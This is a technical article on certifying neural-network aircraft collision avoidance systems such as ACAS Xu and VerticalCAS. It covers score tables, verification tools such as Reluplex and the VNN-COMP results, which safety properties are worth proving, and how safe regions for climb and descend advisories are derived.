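# Certifying neural-network collision avoidance in aircraft: safety properties, safe regions and what verification proves

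## Collision avoidance advisories and the networks that compress them

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks the traffic around an aircraft and issues an instruction to the pilot when a collision looks likely. It is the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic control, and does most of its work in the final minute before a possible impact, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). Large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses hand-written rules, since the 1990s. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses a very large table of numbers that engineers compute in advance. For about a decade, researchers have been training small neural networks to reproduce such tables in a fraction of the memory.

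A network of this kind agrees with its table most of the time. The disagreements are hard to find because people cannot interpret the weights and no simulator can run every possible encounter. The authority that approves the equipment for flight still has to know that the network never gives dangerous advice. Formal verification is one way to check this, using mathematical proof instead of sampling the network's behaviour.

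The *ownship* is the aircraft that carries the collision avoidance system, and the *intruder* is the other aircraft. An *advisory* is an instruction to the pilot, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". Engineers usually count *near mid-air collisions* (NMACs) rather than model contact between airframes. An NMAC occurs when the two aircraft are simultaneously within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. These distances are the radius and half-height of a cylinder centred on the ownship, which the literature calls the *puck*, so an NMAC occurs when the intruder, treated as a point, enters the puck. The definition is cautious, since fewer than one NMAC in ten would be a real collision by an estimate that Katz and colleagues cite. It also means that analysts don't have to account for wingspans.

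### How ACAS X arrives at an advisory

TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and selects the weakest climb or descent that gives enough vertical separation. In dense airspace this produces many nuisance alerts, and changing one rule can change the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. The designers of ACAS X therefore replaced hand-written rules with a Markov decision process, a standard model for making decisions in sequence under uncertainty, and used an optimiser to compute which advisory to issue in each situation.

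Such a model needs a list of states, a list of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. In the vertical version of ACAS X the actions are the advisories. The state consists of the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and a countdown written τ (tau): the seconds left until the horizontal separation falls to 500 ft. A vertical advisory cannot change the horizontal geometry, so the designers folded all of it into that one number. With horizontal distance $r$, puck radius $r_p$ and closing speed $r_v$,

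$$\tau = \frac{r - r_p}{r_v},$$

so an intruder 10,500 ft away and closing at 500 ft/s has a τ of 20 seconds.

The transition probabilities allow for an intruder that accelerates at random and a pilot who may respond late. The reward function assigns a very large penalty to a collision state and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert. If the chance of collision is 5% without an advisory and 1% with a climb advisory, the expected scores are −0.05 and −0.02, so the system should advise a climb. If the chances are 0.8% and 0.1%, the scores are −0.008 and −0.011, so it should issue no advisory.

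Dynamic programming extends this comparison to whole encounters. It starts at τ = 0, where the outcome is known, and works backwards a step at a time, so that the value of acting now already includes the value of acting well later. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the update as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

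Here $R$ is the immediate reward for taking advisory $a$ in state $s$, $T$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The final values $Q(s,a)$ form the *score table*, which has one value for each advisory in each state on a grid. In each state, the system chooses the advisory with the best value.

When a collision is so close that no manoeuvre can prevent it, the optimal entry in the table is "clear of conflict" (COC), the advisory that no action is needed, because an alert would incur a penalty without preventing the collision.

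Sensor noise makes the exact state uncertain in flight, so the system takes a weighted average of each advisory's scores over several estimates of the state and chooses the advisory with the best average. It also adds corrections for factors outside the model, for example to inhibit descents near the ground. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined run 13, a development version of ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners. Run 13 had 16 vertical advisories besides COC, and its score table combined two sub-tables of 698,819 and 38,053,125 grid points.

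### Table size and the case for a network

The memory problem is worst for horizontal advisories, which need more state variables. The table for ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, has seven dimensions. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the raw table took up hundreds of gigabytes. After the developers reduced it by a factor of 180, it still held 600 million numbers and needed more than 2 GB. Certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive, so they wanted a version that would run on existing equipment, and judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. Ordinary block compression, which exploits repeated entries, had been adequate for the vertical tables of an earlier ACAS Xa. The vertical networks in the verification literature are therefore better seen as a convenient test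 case than as a response to a pressing need to save memory.

A neural network compresses the table by replacing its stored numbers with a formula. The network takes the state as input, passes it through several *hidden layers* of simple units, and outputs the scores. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), the function $\max(0, x)$, which changes negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs approximate the table's scores, so the aircraft only has to store the weights instead of the table.

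The network needs to reproduce both the table's scores and its choice of best advisory. The system uses the scores to average over uncertain states and to combine several intruders. In many states, however, the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a tiny numerical error can change the advice. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. It penalises the network more when it undervalues the table's best advisory or overvalues one of the others. The network kept the table's turning advisories in 90–94% of cases with this loss, compared with 72–74% with the usual squared error.

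The single large network took up 2.4 MB, and its advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of all states. Because it was also fifty times slower than a table lookup, 45 small networks replaced it, one for each combination of previous advisory and τ value. Only one of them runs at a time. In ten million simulated encounters, the 45 networks had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, and somewhat more reversals of direction. The difference is about two NMACs per million encounters, so calling the networks "no worse than the table" is safer than calling them "better".

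Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, which compares five of the widely used prototype networks with ACAS Xu tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of points where the tables gave COC, but on only 57–70% of points where they called for a turn. The networks probably learned from a different edition of the tables, which may explain some of the disagreement. The tables in this test had about 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the 2018 table had 120 million in all. Still, because COC fills most of the table, a network can score well overall while doing poorly where a manoeuvre is needed.

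### VerticalCAS

Much of the ACAS X work is not public, which makes it awkward to use for developing verification methods. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) built an open substitute, VerticalCAS, in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. VerticalCAS is a much simplified system that issues vertical advisories and is loosely based on an early ACAS Xa prototype. They state explicitly that it is not the system that will fly on real aircraft.

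Its five inputs are the ones described above for the vertical logic. Relative altitude runs from −8,000 to 8,000 ft, and each aircraft's vertical rate from −100 to 100 ft/s. Each of the nine advisories except COC limits the ownship's vertical rate and sets a minimum acceleration, given as a fraction of $g$ (the acceleration of gravity). In the model, the pilot accelerates at no less than this minimum until the aircraft complies.

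| Advisory | Meaning | Permitted vertical rate (ft/min) | Acceleration | Previous advisories it may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC | Clear of conflict | any | g/4 | any |
| DNC | Do not climb | 0 or below | g/4 | any |
| DND | Do not descend | 0 or above | g/4 | any |
| DES1500 | Descend | −1,500 or below | g/4 | any |
| CL1500 | Climb | +1,500 or above | g/4 | any |
| SDES1500 | Strengthened descent | −1,500 or below | g/3 | any except COC, DNC, DND |
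| SCL1500 | Strengthened climb | +1,500 or above | g/3 | any except COC, DNC, DND |
| SDES2500 | Strengthened descent | −2,500 or below | g/3 | only the four strengthened ones |
| SCL2500 | Strengthened climb | +2,500 or above | g/3 | only the four strengthened ones |

A pilot in level flight who follows a CL1500 advisory by accelerating at g/4 takes about three seconds to reach the target climb rate and gains about 39 ft in that time.

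The restrictions in the last column prevent the system from startling the pilot with an extreme advisory straight after "clear of conflict". The strengthened 1,500 ft/min advisories become available once the pilot has an ordinary climb or descent advisory, and the 2,500 ft/min advisories only after a strengthened 1,500 ft/min one. The word "strengthened" is slightly misleading, because SDES1500 may follow CL1500, in which case it reverses the first manoeuvre and calls for a more forceful one.

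Julian and colleagues trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network takes the other four variables as inputs, has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, and produces a score for each possible advisory. VerticalCAS uses the advisory with the highest score. Each network has 270 ReLUs and roughly 11,000 adjustable numbers, so the whole set takes up about 400 kB at four bytes a number. Because the table returns COC when an NMAC is unavoidable, VerticalCAS uses the advisory for τ = 6 whenever τ is below 6 seconds. On a plot, the networks' advisories look much like the table's, with smoother borders between regions.

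### Four systems with similar names

People often quote results for one of these systems as if they held for another. VerticalCAS itself has two versions. The later one, which Julian and Kochenderfer published with a horizontal companion, HorizontalCAS, has smaller networks and assumes the intruder is in level flight.

| System | Advisories | Form of the logic |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X as standardised | vertical in Xa; vertical and horizontal in Xu | score tables |
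| Early ACAS Xu prototype networks | 5 horizontal | 45 networks, 5 inputs each, 6 hidden layers of 50 |
| VerticalCAS, safe-region version | 9 vertical | 9 networks, 4 inputs each, 6 hidden layers of 45 |
| VerticalCAS, later version | 9 vertical | 9 networks, 3 inputs each, 5 hidden layers of 25 |
| HorizontalCAS | 5 horizontal | 40 networks, 3 inputs each, 5 hidden layers of 25 |

The sign convention differs between systems. The ACAS Xu prototype networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, while VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS choose the one with the highest. Compression figures also depend on what the table and the networks cover. The later VerticalCAS networks take 103 kB and the table takes 1.22 GB, but the table covers 39 intruder vertical rates and the networks only one. For a single rate, the saving is closer to 300-fold than 12,000-fold.

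Only the table-based system has reached regulators. Standards bodies have published performance standards for ACAS Xa, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued the technical order that lets manufacturers build to them. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that US and European regulators have acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. As of October 2026, there is no known public report of a neural version in certified or operational use. This is weaker evidence than a regulator's statement that none exists, but recent papers also suggest that none does. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues treats neural compression as research and says that certifying systems with such components will require new regulatory processes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still describes certification as a goal and calls both open-source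 systems proofs of concept.

### What a solver can be asked

Simulation tests a finite number of points, but a network also produces outputs for all the points in between. Verification tools check whole regions. A *query* specifies a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the tool checks whether any input in the region makes the network meet the condition. The condition describes the failure. For example, to check that a network never gives COC in some dangerous region, the analyst specifies that region and the condition "COC has the best score". If the result is *satisfiable*, the tool returns a counterexample, an input that violates the property. If it is *unsatisfiable*, no such input exists and the property holds.

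Two neurons are enough to see how this works. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduce their solver with a network that has one input $x$ and one output $y$:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

The network's output $y$ is $|x|$. The query is whether $y$ can lie between 0.5 and 1 while $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and then repairs the constraints that are violated. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The first neuron must then supply 0.5, which requires $x = 0.5$. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and correctly returns zero. Every constraint holds, so the query is satisfiable.

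Suppose the query is now whether $y$ can reach 0.5 while $x$ stays between −0.4 and 0.4. Testing values of $x$ would suggest that it can't, but wouldn't prove it, because the range contains infinitely many values. Splitting the problem into two cases does prove it. If $x$ is zero or more, then $y = x$, which is at most 0.4. If $x$ is negative, then $y = -x$, which is also at most 0.4. No input in the range makes $y$ reach 0.5, so the query is unsatisfiable.

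The argument works because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and once each ReLU is fixed to one piece, only linear arithmetic remains. The difficulty is the number of cases, since a VerticalCAS network with 270 ReLUs has in principle 2²⁷⁰ combinations, around 10⁸¹. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs are not enough, and uses bounds on the inputs to show that many ReLUs can only be on one piece. On the ACAS Xu prototypes, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries with a four-hour limit, while none of the five general-purpose solvers they tried solved more than three.

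A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if it always reaches a decision given enough time. Reluplex is both in theory, but the problem is NP-complete (no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case), and some of the queries on the prototype networks ran out of time. The soundness proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the program uses floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors. The program measures the accumulated error at intervals and rebuilds its equations when the error grows too large. Its developers say this safeguard raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness. A wrong "satisfiable" result is easy to catch because anyone can run the network on the counterexample, but an "unsatisfiable" result comes with no counterexample to check.

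## Which safety properties can be asked of a network

A solver checks whatever property an engineer encodes, so the value of a proof depends on that choice. Researchers have tried five kinds of property on collision avoidance networks. In the table below, $x$ is an encounter state as the network receives it, and $N(x)$ is the advisory with the best score in that state.

| Kind of property | Logical form | What a proof implies about collisions |
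|---|---|---|
| Expected output in a box of inputs | for every $x$ in a box $B$, $N(x)$ belongs to a set of acceptable advisories | nothing directly |
| Local robustness | for every $x$ within $\delta$ of a chosen state $x_0$, $N(x) = N(x_0)$ | nothing directly; the advice may be consistently wrong |
| Agreement with the score table | for every state $s$ in the table, $N(s)$ is the table's advisory | the network does as well as the table in those states |
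| Advisories confined to safe regions | for every $x$ and every advisory $a$, if $N(x) = a$ then $x$ lies in the region where $a$ is safe | no NMAC, if the pilot follows $a$ and the aircraft move as the model assumes |
| No NMAC over a whole encounter | from every starting state, and under every motion the model allows, the intruder stays outside the puck | no NMAC, within the limits of the model |

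Box properties and local robustness need only the network and a few numbers from the engineer, which is probably why verification research began with them. The other three kinds also need either the score table or a model of how the aircraft move.

### Expected outputs in a box of inputs

A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the property specifies which outputs are acceptable everywhere inside it. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties of roughly this form for the ACAS Xu prototype networks. The inputs are the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, its bearing $\theta$ from the ownship's nose, its heading $\psi$ relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of both aircraft. Because these networks advise turns, their τ is the time until vertical separation is lost. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds.

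Property 3 concerns a head-on encounter at close range. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, its box is

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960.$$

The intruder is less than 3.5° from straight ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, and both aircraft are doing more than 560 knots. The property requires that COC never have the lowest (winning) score. Reluplex searched the box for a state where COC wins and proved that none exists for any of the 42 networks tested, taking just under eight hours in total. The test left out three networks, those with COC as the previous advisory and a τ of 60 seconds or more, presumably because COC is a sensible advisory in those cases.

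Properties 1 and 2 cover the same input region, in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 ft away (about nine nautical miles) and flying at 60 ft/s or less, while the ownship is flying at 1,145 ft/s or more. Property 1 is that the score for COC is at most 1,500. Reluplex proved this on 41 networks and timed out on four. Even where the property holds, another advisory may score lower than COC and be selected instead.

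Property 2 is that COC is never the worst of the five advisories, and Reluplex found violations on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable, in effect faulting the property, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. This bias explains why COC need not rank first, but less clearly why it should rank last.

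| Property | Claim | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same box: COC is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and head-on: never COC | 42 | all proved |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never COC | 42 | all proved |
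| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | refuted |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | proved |

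Reluplex settled 166 of these 171 queries in about ten days of computing, proving the property in 130 and finding a violation in 36. Checking box properties can find real errors, and the violation of property 8 pointed to one. The counterexample was a state in which the network disagreed with the score table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

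Their connection with collisions is much weaker. None of the ten refers to a collision, and some of the boxes cover states in which the advisory can hardly affect whether one occurs. In the box for property 3, the aircraft close at 1,940 ft/s or more, so the intruder comes within 500 ft in at most two-thirds of a second. A strong turn, at 3° per second, moves the ownship about 12 ft sideways in that time. If the aircraft have already lost vertical separation (τ = 0), an NMAC occurs regardless of what the network advises. If τ is 5 seconds or more and both aircraft hold their courses, the intruder is well over a mile behind before vertical separation is lost, so there is no NMAC to avoid. The box for property 5 covers distances of 250 to 400 ft at τ = 0, so an NMAC is already happening in every state it contains.

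A controller can also pass such checks and then hit an intruder that it had plenty of time to avoid. Suppose it alternates between strong left and strong right once a second. Its networks for "previous advisory strong left" always output strong right, and all the others always output strong left. This controller never outputs COC, so all its networks satisfy properties 3 and 4.

For example, an intruder might start dead ahead at the same altitude, 8,200 ft away, with both aircraft flying at the speeds HorizontalCAS assumes, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. The alternating turns nearly cancel out, so the ownship drifts sideways by about 5 ft each second. The aircraft pass roughly 110 ft apart, well inside the puck. A steady strong left turn from the same starting point would have kept them more than 2,200 ft apart.

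The other eight properties do not rule this out. For an intruder dead ahead and a τ of 40 seconds or less, only properties 3 and 4 restrict which advisory the controller gives. A controller could therefore alternate in those encounters, behave well everywhere else, and satisfy all ten. Julian and Kochenderfer call properties of this kind "only sanity checks that ought to hold" and add that they don't guarantee safety over time. That seems right, but such checks are still worth running, since a network that fails one may have a fault.

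### Current verifiers on the same ten properties

The ten properties have since become a standard test for verifiers. Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs tools from different research groups on the same problems, on hardware of equal cost. Its ACAS Xu set has 186 instances. It tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, without the exemptions of 2017, and the other six on one network each. A tool has 116 seconds for each instance.

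*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that ranked seven tools on benchmarks including the ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN came first overall. It computes linear bounds on each layer's possible outputs across the whole box of inputs, and splits the problem into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose to settle it.

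Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field had grown to thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. Vibecheck's developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Six more tools settled over 95%, though two of those also returned some wrong answers. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 92. It searches for counterexamples, then bounds the network's outputs in two passes, the second more refined. By comparison, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for its proofs of property 1. For questions of this form on these small networks, computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

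The 47 violations are not necessarily all dangerous. If the 2017 results hold, 35 of them concern property 2, which Katz and colleagues had decided not to worry about. Another 11 come from the 20 instances that Reluplex was never run on or could not finish. Some of those are probably the restored exemptions, in which the property forbids COC even though the aircraft are at least a minute from losing vertical separation.

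The competition also shows that researchers can't check the two kinds of answer equally well. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that were outside the stated limits, as long as they were within a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it with an input just outside the limits, and in principle both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the network's output in one fixed software environment.

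A claim that a property holds gets no comparable check and counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, received credit for 115 verified ACAS Xu instances, even though its developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that other software can check. For now, three separately written tools agree on every instance, which is decent evidence that the answers are right, though a certifier would probably want more.

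### Local robustness

Robustness properties come from work on image classifiers, where someone can change an image slightly and the network then gives it a different label. A network is *δ-locally robust* at a state $x_0$ if

$$N(x) = N(x_0) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \delta,$$

where the norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change in any single input. In collision avoidance the natural use is sensor error. If the network is robust around the true state, and the error in every input is less than δ, the pilot gets the same advisory as with perfect sensors.

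Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points, using five neighbourhood sizes δ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the points, the network was robust for every δ. At the other two, the largest safe δ lay between 0.025 and 0.05. Proof time rose steeply with δ. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1.

The meaning of a given δ depends on how the engineers scale the inputs, because a single δ covers feet, radians and feet per second. If each input were scaled so that its full range had length 1, for example, a δ of 0.05 would allow errors of about 3,000 ft in distance, which is generous, and 18° in bearing. The acceptable δ also differs from point to point, as Katz and colleagues note, so someone has to set it for each one.

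Only a network that always gives the same advisory can be δ-robust at every state, however small δ is, and any useful policy has to switch advisories somewhere. If a network gives COC at one state and strong left at another, the straight line between them can be divided into steps smaller than δ. The advisory changes during at least one of these steps, and the network is not δ-robust there.

The switch can also fall in a very dangerous place. Suppose two aircraft are in level flight, and the vertical system should tell the ownship to descend when the intruder is slightly above it and to climb when the intruder is slightly below. Somewhere near equal altitude, a change of a few feet has to reverse the advisory. Both advisories may be safe there, but a robustness check would still report a failure, and the engineer could remove it only by moving the switching point elsewhere.

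This problem is milder for images, since a change too small to see shouldn't alter the correct label. For aircraft, the certifier has to know in advance where a change of advisory is acceptable, and robustness doesn't define where that is. A successful robustness proof also doesn't rule out bad advice. The alternating controller flies into the puck even though each of its networks ignores its inputs and is therefore robust at every state and for any δ.

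Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which compares the scores instead of the winning advisory. Two copies of the network run on inputs that differ by at most δ, and the property holds if no score differs by more than some ε between the copies. This avoids the switching problem, because scores can change gradually while the winner changes abruptly. But the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the query covers the whole input space. In 2017, Reluplex could prove the property only for small networks.

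The specification format that VNN-COMP introduced in 2026 can describe several networks, or several runs of one network, in a single query. The competition used it for two new sets of 50 ACAS Xu instances each, "monotonic" and "isomorphic". Ladner and colleagues had not yet obtained descriptions of these sets. Even a very small ε would show only that the scores vary smoothly. The alternating controller could give constant scores and so pass with ε = 0.

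### Properties mined from the network itself

All the properties so far need an engineer to write them. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, start from the observation that neural networks often learn from examples without any high-level specification, and their tool extracts candidate properties from the network. Prophecy runs the network on a large set of inputs and records which neurons in one hidden layer are on or off, or their exact values. It then trains a decision tree to predict some feature of the output, such as the chosen label, from those records. Each path through the tree that leads to a single label becomes a rule of the form

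$$\text{for every } x:\quad \sigma(F_l(x)) \Rightarrow P(F(x)),$$

where $F_l(x)$ stands for the neuron values at layer $l$, $\sigma$ is the pattern the tree found in them, and $P$ is the statement about the network's output $F(x)$. For a collision avoidance network, an invented example would be "whenever neuron 12 is on and neuron 31 is off, the network advises strong left".

A rule learned from data may be false for new inputs. Gopinath and colleagues give three example rules for a network that recognises handwritten digits. All three were right for every training image they applied to. On test images, one was still right every time, and the others were right about 95% and 80% of the time.

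Prophecy can therefore pass a rule to Marabou, a verifier built partly by some of the Reluplex developers. Marabou first tries to prove the rule for a box around all the training inputs that fit the pattern. If that fails, Prophecy fixes the neuron values to those of one example, and if that also fails, it fixes the input too. This last step always succeeds because it covers only one input, whose output is already known. A report that Prophecy has "proved" a rule therefore means little unless it gives the size of the region the proof covers.

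Engineers can use mined rules to monitor a network in operation, look for the cause of an error, or split a large verification problem into smaller ones. As safety properties, the rules are fundamentally limited because they describe what the network does, not what it ought to do. If a network wrongly turns the ownship towards the intruder in some set of encounters, Prophecy may well find a compact pattern for that behaviour, and Marabou may prove that the pattern always leads to that turn, even though the turn is dangerous.

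The tool can also learn from outside labels, for instance to find patterns that go with correct answers. Those labels then define what counts as correct. For ACAS X, the obvious source of labels is the score table, and engineers can compare a network with the table directly.

### What a useful property needs

These examples suggest four conditions for a property to be worth proving. One is that violating the property makes some encounter more dangerous. Most of the ten ACAS Xu properties don't meet this condition, and neither does robustness.

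An engineer must also be able to state the property in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, because a solver can constrain nothing else. The pilot's reaction time and the intruder's next manoeuvre are not inputs, and the later VerticalCAS networks don't receive the intruder's vertical rate either. If a property depends on such things, someone must first use a model of the aircraft to work out which input states they make dangerous.

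To be checkable in practice, a property must have linear limits and cover a region that the solver can handle. More properties become checkable as the tools improve. Property 7 covers every distance, bearing and heading that its network accepts, and Reluplex timed out on it in 2017. Three verifiers now take less than two minutes to determine whether it holds.

Finally, a good controller must be able to satisfy the property. No controller can satisfy "no NMAC from any state", because in some states an NMAC is unavoidable. The VerticalCAS table gives COC in those states, so a rule that forbids COC whenever an intruder is close ahead would count a correct entry as an error. A usable property has to exempt those states, which requires identifying them.

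At the end of the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their list of properties and suggest combining the solver with the regions that Jeannin and colleagues derived from aircraft motion, to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. The query would still specify a region of inputs and a forbidden output, as in a box property. But the region would be calculated from where that advisory leads to an NMAC, instead of being based on an engineer's judgment of what looks reasonable.

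## Safe regions for one advisory followed to the end

The regions that Katz and colleagues had in mind came from a study of ACAS X sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the intruder positions, for each advisory, from which no NMAC can occur if the pilot obeys it. These positions form the advisory's *safe region*. In the simplest version, the pilot responds immediately and follows the same advisory for the rest of the encounter.

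### The least a pilot can do

The model describes an advisory by its target vertical rate, $v_{lo}$, and a sign, $w$, which is +1 if the pilot must fly at or above that rate and −1 if at or below it. CL1500 has $w = +1$ and a target of 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min), while "do not climb" has $w = -1$ and a target of zero. The minimum acceleration towards the target is $a_{lo}$. All three are symbols in the proofs, so engineers can change the list of advisories without proving everything again.

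The derivation starts with a head-on encounter, viewed from the side. The intruder is at horizontal distance $r$ and relative altitude $h$, and the aircraft close at a constant speed $r_v$. The ownship's vertical rate $v$, like all vertical rates here, is relative to the intruder, so the intruder stays at one point on the diagram while the ownship moves towards it. If the intruder is in level flight, the relative rates equal the actual ones.

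An advisory such as CL1500 permits infinitely many flight paths, because the pilot may accelerate harder than $a_{lo}$ or climb faster than the target. The *nominal trajectory* is the path of a pilot who does the minimum. It starts with acceleration at exactly $a_{lo}$ and continues at exactly the target rate. For a climb advisory that finds the ownship below its target rate, the change in altitude after $t$ seconds is

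$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} v t + \dfrac{a_{lo}}{2}t^2 & \text{if } t < \dfrac{v_{lo} - v}{a_{lo}},\\[2ex] v_{lo}\, t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

The first piece is a parabola and the second is a straight line. The fraction subtracted in the second piece is the altitude the ownship loses because it needs time to reach the target rate. If the ownship is already climbing faster than the target rate, the pilot may reduce the climb to that rate at once, and the nominal trajectory is a straight line from the start.

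### Moving the puck along the path

The puck travels with the ownship. Its front edge reaches the intruder's horizontal position after $(r - r_p)/r_v$ seconds, which is τ, and its rear edge passes it after $(r + r_p)/r_v$ seconds. An NMAC can occur only between these two times. For a climb advisory, the intruder is safe if it stays more than 100 ft below the nominal trajectory throughout this interval. Every other permitted path is at least as high, so the intruder stays below the puck on those paths too.

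Nothing above the path counts as safe, because CL1500 requires a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min and this version of the model has no upper limit on climb rate or acceleration. If the intruder is 2,000 ft above the ownship, the nominal trajectory may pass far beneath it, but a pilot who climbs hard enough will hit it while still obeying the advisory. The same applies to "do not descend", which permits any rate of climb.

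This makes the region stricter than necessary. No airliner can climb 8,000 ft in two seconds, yet the formula classifies an intruder at that height as a threat. Jeannin and colleagues later add upper limits, typically an acceleration of g/2 and a rate of 10,000 ft/min, which restore a safe area above the path. They need these limits for advisories that the system may still correct.

For a descend advisory, the whole construction is upside down. The safe region is above the puck, and nothing below it counts.

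### A climb advisory with a level intruder

Suppose the intruder is in level flight, the aircraft are closing at 500 ft/s, and the ownship receives CL1500 when τ is 10 seconds. The minimum acceleration is g/4, or about 8.04 ft/s².

If the ownship is also in level flight, it reaches 25 ft/s after 3.1 seconds. Climbing at 25 ft/s for all 10 seconds would gain 250 ft, but the ownship gains 39 ft less because it has to accelerate first, so it ends 211 ft above its starting altitude. The bottom of the puck is 100 ft lower, so the intruder is safe if it is less than about 111 ft above the ownship's starting altitude. A climb advisory can therefore be safe even when the intruder starts slightly higher than the ownship, because the ownship has time to climb over it.

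If the ownship is descending at 25 ft/s when the advisory arrives, its vertical rate has to change by 50 ft/s instead of 25. The altitude loss grows with the square of that change, so it quadruples to 155 ft. The ownship gains only 95 ft, and the limit falls to about −5 ft, which puts an intruder at the same altitude just outside the safe region.

The table gives the altitude limit for other values of τ, in feet relative to the ownship. The intruder must be below this limit when the advisory arrives.

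| τ (s) | Ownship climbing at 25 ft/s | Ownship level | Ownship descending at 25 ft/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −50 | −84 | −139 |
| 5 | +25 | −14 | −124 |
| 10 | +150 | +111 | −5 |
| 20 | +400 | +361 | +245 |

The descending ownship gains almost no altitude between 2 and 5 seconds because it is still pulling out of its descent. It reaches its lowest point, 39 ft below where it started, after 3.1 seconds.

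If the intruder is not level, both $v$ and $v_{lo}$ must be converted into relative rates. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that the target rate in the formulas is relative, unlike the rate the pilot receives. An intruder climbing at 10 ft/s rises 100 ft in 10 seconds, which lowers the limit for a level ownship from +111 to +11 ft.

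### Two formulas for the same region

Jeannin and colleagues write the region in two ways. The *implicit* formula follows directly from the geometry. With $N$ for the set of points on the nominal trajectory of a climb advisory, it is

$$\forall t\;\forall r_n\;\forall h_n\;\Big((r_n, h_n) \in N \;\rightarrow\; |r - r_n| > r_p \;\lor\; h - h_n < -h_p\Big).$$

This means that at every point on the ownship's nominal trajectory, the intruder is either more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below. Replacing the last condition with $w(h - h_n) < -h_p$ also covers descend advisories.

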